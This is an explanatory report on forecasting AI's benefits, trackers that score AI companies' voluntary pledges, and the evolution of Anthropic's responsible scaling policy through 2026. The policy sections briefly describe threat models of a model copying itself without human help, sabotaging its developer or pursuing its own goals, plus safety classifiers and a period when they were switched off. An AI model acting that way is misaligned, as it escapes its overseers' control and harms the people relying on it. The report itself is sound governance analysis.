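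Most expert surveys question a different group each time, so a change in the average may only reflect who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see who changes their mind and who responds well to new evidence.

In the summer of 2026, the panel forecast AI's benefits under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers.

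| Measure | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

An 80 percent fall in deaths from three of the world's worst infections would be a huge benefit, but it would not come until 2050 and would still leave half a million deaths a year. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would do much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Others replied that AI might reduce poverty.

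The gap of 1.15 million deaths may not equal the number of lives AI would save. Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus said in the Federation of American Scientists' interview *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey* that conditional forecasts give "the difference" between taking an action and not taking it. That holds only if the two imagined worlds are otherwise alike. A world with rapid AI progress might also be more peaceful or spend more on research, either of which could also save lives.

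*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly all of the panel's forecasts were much more cautious than AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

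Even professionals can misreport a probability. The panel estimated what percentage of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the institute had published those percentages as the probability of each scenario, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. An expected share of votes can differ greatly from the probability of a scenario. If every member is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer will be 25 percent, even though nobody thinks "rapid" could win a majority. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

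### When people dispute the answer

In 2016 two people bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat, grown from animal cells, by 2021. The terms were detailed enough to include a maximum menu price of $100, but as the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling a dish, according to Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. The bettors needed an arbiter to settle the dispute and make the terms more precise. A promise that hospitals will "routinely" use an AI-designed drug would be open to the same kind of dispute.

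The proposed resolution council, a panel that rules on questions with no clean data source, would appoint such an arbiter from the start. The council could also judge counterfactuals, such as whether scientists would have found a particular drug by 2035 without AI. Several experts could read the laboratory's records and vote, since statistics alone can't resolve that question.

The drawback is that people would forecast the council's opinion, which may differ from the truth. According to *AI safety forecasting questions*, the council might know no more than the forecasters on some subjects, such as how dangerous an AI model is. The council would work best where evidence exists but takes weeks to examine, as with a drug's origins. It should publish its reasoning and a few sample rulings before forecasting begins, so that people know how it interprets the terms.

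### Bets offered to executives

Some critics have asked technology executives to bet on their predictions. In May 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, had matched the offer and that others had raised the total to $500,000. To win, Musk would have needed AI to pass at least three of five tests, such as understanding a film, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Musk had not replied when the article appeared on 3 June, a few days after the first offer.

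His silence is weak evidence about what he believed. As Wadhwa and Marcus admit, half a million dollars means little to someone so rich, and losing would have been embarrassing. The terms also left room for argument over what makes a cook "competent". But some people do accept bets like this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already made a related one with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

Both bets were about what AI can do, so Musk could have won his even if AI had cured no patients. A bet on benefits would need terms more like those in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), which gives a 75 percent chance, provided humanity survives, that a therapy will substantially slow or reverse ageing before 2040. To count, the therapy must lower the average biological age of at least 100 people by ten years or more, improve at least two measures of health by 25 percent, and cause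 no severe side effects. The paper also gives an 80 percent chance that by 2050 humanity will be able to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level for less than 1 percent of one year's world economic output. That forecast could come true without anyone removing the carbon, but it is far more precise than "fixing the climate". Sam Altman could publish a similar forecast without placing a bet.

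### Is a public probability worth having?

The long wait for answers is a serious weakness of forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *When will the average survival rate of all cancers exceed 75%?* (2018) may not resolve until 2049, so some of its 93 forecasters could wait three decades for a score. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* (2025), forecasters collectively gave a 9 percent chance that the FDA would let a new drug into human trials based on computer studies alone by the end of 2035. RAND closed the question after three weeks and will never score it.

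Betting real money doesn't fully fix the weak incentives on long-range questions. Suppose a share that pays $1 if all diseases are cured by November 2034 trades at 4 cents. Someone certain that it won't happen could buy the opposite share for 96 cents and collect $1 eight years later. That return is about 0.5 percent a year, less than most savings accounts pay, so the price might stay at 4 cents even if no trader believed it. On Metaculus, people compete mainly for rankings, prizes and the satisfaction of being right, and those rewards can also take decades to arrive.

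Questions that cover a shorter period help. In Good Judgment Open's *Between 9 February 2026 and 29 May 2026, how many of the* (2026), the drug company Roche asked how many of four AI drug companies, including Isomorphic Labs, would announce an application to begin human trials of a new drug. The criteria listed the kinds of application that counted in America, China, Hong Kong and Australia, and allowed applications made with a partner. Early on, the crowd put the chance that no more than one company would do so at 85 percent. A developer could arrange a question like this for every early step towards a cure.

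AI may also make up for the shortage of human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on a standard set of questions. Such a system could forecast every milestone within minutes. But neither AI systems nor people have a track record of forecasting cures that take ten years to develop, and a developer's own AI would be a poor choice for judging that developer's promises.

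The hardest limit to overcome is that companies can ignore forecasts. A forecast cannot make Isomorphic start a trial or OpenAI pay out a grant. Scott Alexander once predicted that large prediction markets would revolutionise society. He thinks the markets work fairly well, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that he doesn't "feel revolutionized".

Forecasting platforms can help the public judge how much a developer's promise means. If forecasters give a milestone a 95 percent chance on the day a developer announces it, the developer deserves little praise for meeting it. At 40 percent, the milestone is a real test. At 4 percent, most forecasters don't expect the developer to meet it, and the developer should explain what it knows that they don't. In January 2025, a public forecast of, say, 25 percent for Isomorphic's first target date would have given investors and patients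 11 months' warning that the company would probably miss it.

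## Who tracks companies' pledges, and what have they found?

Forecasters can estimate how likely a company is to keep a promise, but someone still has to check whether it did. Pledge trackers do this for companies, much as journalists have long marked politicians' election promises as kept or broken. Several trackers now follow AI developers. Most cover safety promises, but one has also scored a promise to help with cancer and climate change.

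### From a pledge to a score

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published their own check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in August. They first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, the companies promised in one sentence to empower their safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, so that sentence became four indicators.

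Next, the researchers collected what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts. They used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed, and left out leaks and news reports. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores each. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. The whole team discussed the other 117, settled on a final score for each, and published its reasons.

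The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and sound so that people can tell where they came from | 92 percent |
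| Report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and risks | 64 percent |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55 percent |
| Share information about dangers with governments and other companies | 53 percent |
| Have testers attack their models to find dangers | 35 percent |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35 percent |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34 percent |
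| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 17 or 23 percent |

The top score is misleading. Eight of the 16 companies got full marks for marking images and sound because their main models produce neither. These automatic points make up 32 of the 256 points the companies earned in total, or one in eight. The average for protecting model weights is 23 percent if Palantir, a data software company, gets full marks and 17 percent if it gets none. The paper includes both figures because Palantir does not build frontier models and so has no such weights to protect. Leaving out every indicator that didn't apply to a company lowers the overall average from 53 percent to about 50.

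### The promise about cancer and climate

In the eighth commitment, the companies agreed to support research and development of AI that can "help meet society's greatest challenges", such as climate change, the early detection and prevention of cancer, and cyber threats. They also promised to support AI training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

To earn the point for research, a company had to contribute its models, close collaboration or other resources to work on a widely recognised problem, for public benefit rather than profit. Giving money alone did not count. Nine companies qualified: the six in the table below, plus Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce.

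| Company | What the scorers considered | Point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work with Color Health to get cancer patients treated sooner | Yes |
| Google | AI projects to support researchers in healthcare and energy management | Yes |
| IBM | $30 million of technology and services for water management | Yes |
| Meta | A climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| Palantir | Software to help an energy company with the shift to green energy | Yes |
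| Scale AI | A partnership with a think tank on international security | Yes |
| Amazon | AI services sold to firms that develop drugs or manage energy use | No, because the work was commercial |
| Cohere | A project to make AI work in more languages | No, because the problem was not comparable to cancer |
| Anthropic | Nothing relevant found | No |

None of the nine companies had to show that doctors had found cancers earlier or that anyone had emitted less carbon dioxide. They had promised only to support research, which is an input, and had not said how much. Amazon would earn no point even if a paying customer used its AI to discover a cancer drug.

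The points also don't show that the commitment caused the work. Meta earned its points for research and training with a climate partnership and a free course on deep learning. Wang and colleagues' sources for both are from 2022, the year before Meta made the commitment.

Anthropic scored zero on all three parts of the eighth commitment. Less than three months before the cut-off, its chief executive had published the most detailed predictions any developer has made about curing disease. The score is fair under the rules, because predicting cures does not count as supporting research. It also shows that a company's claims about AI's benefits are a poor guide to the work it does to deliver them, or at least to the work it discloses.

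Eight companies earned the point for training students and workers, and the evidence includes some output milestones with a number and a date. Amazon aimed to give AI skills training to 2 million people by 2025, IBM to train 2 million by 2026, and Adobe to reach 30 million learners by 2030. But each company earned its point for launching a programme. A tracker could check in 2031 how many people completed the training.

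No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, partly because the scorers set a strict test. A programme had to be educational, involve more than a single event, and cover AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the scorers denied OpenAI the point because the fund's description covered only capabilities.

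### Newer trackers

Scores like these go out of date quickly. Google got 86 percent for public reporting, but three months after the cut-off it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a key safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the American government and at an international summit.

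The most prominent regular assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in broad areas such as risk assessment, rather than scoring each indicator yes or no, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

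Expert graders can judge the quality of a safety plan, which a yes-or-no indicator may miss. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see where the experts disagreed. None of the 37 indicators concerns benefits, so curing Alzheimer's would not improve a company's grade. That is reasonable for a safety index, but it means the index cannot be used to update the scores for the eighth White House commitment.

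The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Without a live record like this, a company can rewrite a promise on its website with few people noticing. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* comes closer to tracking benefits, since it covers what models do once people are using them. But it measures how well 13 organisations document those impacts, not whether the impacts are good.

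In *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI compares company leaders' words with their actions. One entry contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with the company's later boast that a new model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The list has no scoring rules and includes only inconsistencies, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of its promises a company keeps. It also mixes promises with forecasts, which people can revise without breaking a commitment. For example, it includes Sam Altman saying that AGI will change the world less than people think, after he had warned that AI could mean "lights out for all of us".

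### What companies tell the G7

Companies also report on themselves. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched a process that produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries, publishes companies' accounts of how they follow the code. The first round of reporting began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

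In the form's section on benefits, companies describe the research or investment they are pursuing to "maximize socio-economic and environmental benefits from AI", and give examples. This wording encourages companies to list inputs, as OpenAI does in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). OpenAI describes a free website that teaches people about AI, exercises for policymakers, and support for eight non-profits that work in health, education and farming.

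Digital Green, one of OpenAI's partners, is working to bring an AI farming assistant to 12 Indian states. OpenAI says this will end up "increasing farmer income", but doesn't say by how much or by when. In Kenya, the company Kytabu was testing a learning app in ten schools and planned to offer it "eventually" to all 33,000 schools in the country. That plan is the nearest thing to a target among the report's projects, but it has no date and appears to be Kytabu's, not OpenAI's.

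Other first-round reports had similar weaknesses. According to UDLAP, a Mexican university, most described risk management in general terms and gave few quantitative measures. Brookings, an American think tank, called for stronger checks on the information in them. The benefits section would be far more useful with one more question: "What result do you expect, by what date, and did you achieve the result you gave last time?"

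### How far can readers trust the scores?

Companies can fairly complain that trackers treat a lack of public evidence as failure. Apart from the one on public reporting, the White House commitments did not require companies to publish evidence that they had kept them. A zero from Wang and colleagues can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence. OpenAI, for example, got a zero on whether it had a programme to detect employees who might steal its secrets. In April 2025, less than four months after the cut-off, OpenAI told the G7 that it had a dedicated team for this. If the team already existed in 2024, the zero was wrong. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret from potential thieves.

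A tracker can reduce this problem by using more than two labels. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, followed 27 companies that had signed an accord on AI and elections. It labelled some promises "commitment met per self-report", so readers could see that the only evidence was the company's word. A tracker could add "broken" for clear failures and "no evidence" for when a company has said nothing.

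Vague promises cause a different problem because the scorers have to decide what the words mean. Two people who each awarded points at random to 53 percent of the pairs would agree about half the time, so agreement of 75.6 percent is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers also refined their criteria while scoring, so no company could have known the exact test in advance. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, but another team could reasonably have withheld it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

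Some decisions look inconsistent. Amazon lost the research point because it was selling its services, but Palantir earned it for a partnership with an energy company, which was probably commercial too. Because the researchers published their reasons for every score, readers can find such cases and recalculate the totals. Clearer promises would prevent many of these inconsistencies.

Trackers also tend to reward disclosure more than performance. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise. The White House scores, like Ketan Joshi's audit of climate claims, depend more on documents than on the work behind them. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies also earn credit on one of its indicators for answering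 the institute's own survey. But the institute also uses results from outside safety tests, which companies cannot improve just by writing a better policy. A tracker of benefit promises could similarly use trial registries, school test scores and audited accounts.

### Does tracking change what companies do?

Tracking leads to some disclosure. Five of the nine companies in the summer 2026 index answered the institute's survey, and 12 of the 27 companies in the elections accord replied when the Brennan Center asked for more information. There is much less evidence that tracking changes what companies do.

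The best-known older index of technology companies comes from Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored internet and telecoms firms since 2015 on how well they respect their users' rights. Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) examined the 2018 edition through internal documents and interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that strengthened social movements. Campaigners might go on to change a company's behaviour, but this finding does not show that companies treated their users better because of the scores.

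Companies that filed G7 reports said the process had brought internal benefits, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is weak evidence because the companies volunteered to report and were judging the effects on themselves.

Comparisons between companies can mislead too. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership itself earned each company two of the 30 points, because the forum counts as a way to share information. The members also include the biggest developers of advanced AI, which have more staff to write safety documents and face more questions about safety. Their higher average therefore may not mean that joining the group makes companies keep their promises.

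Early signatories also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. But six of the first seven are members of the forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, so signing early probably explains little of the difference.

Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, four received worse grades, three stayed the same and one improved. The institute's latest index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Companies can also stop cooperating, as xAI did in 2026 when it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. But the grades might have fallen further without the index, and some of the changes may reflect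 differences in grading, because the institute had added two indicators and one expert since the previous edition.

A tracker could test whether publishing scores leads companies to keep more of their promises. It could collect 100 promises from many companies, score them all privately, and publish the scores for 50 chosen at random. A year later it would score all 100 again. If companies had kept more of the 50 with published scores, publicity would be the likely reason. The test would probably underestimate the effect, because a company embarrassed by one published score might start keeping its other promises too.

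## What happened to the binding promises in responsible scaling policies?

AI developers have made much firmer promises about safety than about benefits. The best known dates from 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, a set of rules linking its models' dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic said it would pause work on a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Other developers copied the idea, and several governments have since built laws on it. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

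### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. Under Anthropic's policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. These included filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop development or deployment.

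A conditional promise suits events whose timing nobody can predict. Anthropic had to decide in advance what it would do once a model could help make a weapon, but it didn't have to predict when that would happen. Somebody still has to judge whether the condition has been met, and Anthropic gave itself that job.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The promise still covered all future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

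Anthropic hoped rivals would follow, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. By early 2026, 11 other companies had such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

### What the policy achieved

The policy's clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. To meet the standard, it had developed classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build them, though it might have built them anyway. Some other developers now use similar classifiers.

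The safeguards had a large gap. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with its bioweapon classifiers off. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. A company can announce that it has kept an if-then commitment and later find that it hadn't fully done so, which is a reason to keep checking after it first reports success.

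### Where it bent

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, which could make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it was unusually open about them. But its remedy for three of the four included changing the policy. For example, it extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

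The same update changed what some thresholds meant. Under the first version, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Under the second, it triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided it didn't warrant ASL-3.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company activated ASL-3, and narrowed the security standard the company had to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it meant the company could meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

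The policy also had an escape clause about competitors, which Anthropic widened in 2024 to cover a more common situation. According to a footnote by Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could do so if another company was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

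By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to publish a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required subjective judgments. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had by then done much of what crossing it would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it no longer had to do the same for the next model.

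### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that Anthropic can't make safe enough | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | Required at a future threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
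| Existing protections against biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public list of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Public account of the dangers | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

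Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are contained, in which case Anthropic would wait until it had matched them. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that this omits the most likely situation, a close competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

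### Why Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The policy says that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND has defined a security standard meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, but describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

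It was also hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Ambiguity matters because the old policy rewarded silence. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A company that cared only about money would stay silent whenever

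cost of declaring > P(discovery) × cost of discovery

where P(discovery) is the chance that outsiders find out. Suppose a pause would cost $5 billion, outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden crossing, and discovery would cost the company $10 billion in lost business. Silence has an expected cost of $1 billion, so it is the cheaper choice. When tests are ambiguous, outsiders can rarely prove anything, and the chance of discovery falls further.

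Version 3.0 deals with this by making it much less burdensome for a company to declare a threshold crossed. A company could instead let an outside judge with access to its data make the declaration. That would keep the promise intact while reducing the temptation to avoid a declaration.

### What critics said

Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, the safety levels were meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would either keep its word, even at great expense, or have to admit that it hadn't. He described the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". It has no check that a model must pass before release, and where it calls for developers to give a "strong argument" that a model is safe, Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong.

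The promise was in the first sentence of the 2025 version, and its escape clause was in a footnote. Anthropic can reply that the clause was always there, but Williams and Freund write that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct people who read it that way. They expect some of those people to trust its new commitments less.

Their verdict is mixed. They first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, which they think makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because it is honest, and because Anthropic's new risk reports contain more than any other leading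 developer discloses in a structured way.

They also say that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its new safety goals, whatever competitors did. This is a strong point, because the argument about falling behind applies much more to a long pause than to a budget.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. This doesn't show that they were following Anthropic, since all four companies faced similar competition.

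### The threshold Anthropic did declare

Anthropic revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, reworded it again. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

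Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also rewrote the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company crosses it if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation probably explains much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year makes AI development 9 times more effective, through more computing power and better methods, a year at double the pace would have to make it about 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

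Anthropic said in its August risk report that progress was less than twice as fast as normal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the private version and calculated from its figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

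On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, as version 3.4 allows, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

This supports Anthropic's argument about incentives, because the company declared a threshold crossed once doing so placed little burden on it. But Anthropic may have disclosed the news because it had a legal reason to, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Consistent with this, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

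The timing also supports the critics. The old policy had a threshold closely resembling the new one, and meeting it would probably have required security against theft by governments, or a pause. Anthropic dropped that requirement less than nine months before declaring the new threshold met. The current policy instead calls for steps such as ambitious security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development and reports that outsiders review.

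Outside reviewers have already disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the first risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But the company can still limit what readers learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

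### A delay nobody had promised

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company might extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. No if-then commitment required the delay. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

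A company can therefore slow down without having promised to, and investors don't always punish it. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy. A voluntary delay also protects the public less than a promised one, because Anthropic could have skipped it without breaking its word.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the law to slow every developer instead. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much more a company will accept if its competitors must do the same.

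### Laws built on the policies

Governments have turned part of the voluntary system into a legal duty. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to create frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on those risks. In the EU, a code of practice provides the details and calls for similar reports.

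SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. The developer can still weaken that framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so its responsible scaling policy remains voluntary. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic now prefers "goals" to "commitments" partly to avoid breaking laws like SB 53. If so, punishing companies for broken promises may lead them to make fewer promises.

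In his November essay, Amodei argued that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The laws concern catastrophic risks, not benefits, so they don't help anyone check a promise to cure Alzheimer's.

### If-then promises about benefits

A company can build a filter, but it can't guarantee a cure. An if-then promise about benefits should therefore commit the company to an action it controls. For example:

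> If a drug designed by our AI beats placebo in a registered Phase 2 trial by the end of 2032, we will start paying for its Phase 3 trial within 12 months, up to $300 million.

The trial registry and the published result would show whether the condition had been met. Because spending is capped, the company knows the worst case when it makes the promise, unlike Anthropic when it promised to meet safety levels it hadn't yet defined. The company could avoid paying by never running a Phase 2 trial, so it should also commit to starting one by a set date.

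The choice of condition matters because it affects whether a company gains by declaring the condition met or by denying it. A developer normally wants to announce that it has reached a benefit milestone, whereas it may want to hide that it has crossed a safety threshold. But if it promised to give 10 percent of its computing power to medical research once "powerful AI" arrived, it could save a lot of money by insisting that powerful AI hadn't arrived, just as the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. An outside adjudicator would help in both cases.

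Competition is a weaker excuse for breaking a promise about benefits than for breaking a promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if it pauses, a less careful company may build something dangerous first, but if such a company cures Alzheimer's first, patients still get the cure. A developer could say that while it spends money on medical trials, its competitors will spend theirs on better models, but a fixed budget limits that disadvantage, unlike an open-ended pause.

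Safety and benefit promises share a weakness, which is that the developer making them can rewrite them. Anthropic's board approves changes to its responsible scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. A developer promising benefits could guard against this by giving a year's notice of any change and having the adjudicator record a weakened target as a missed one. The developer could still change its mind about paying for a trial, but the original promise would still be in force when it did.

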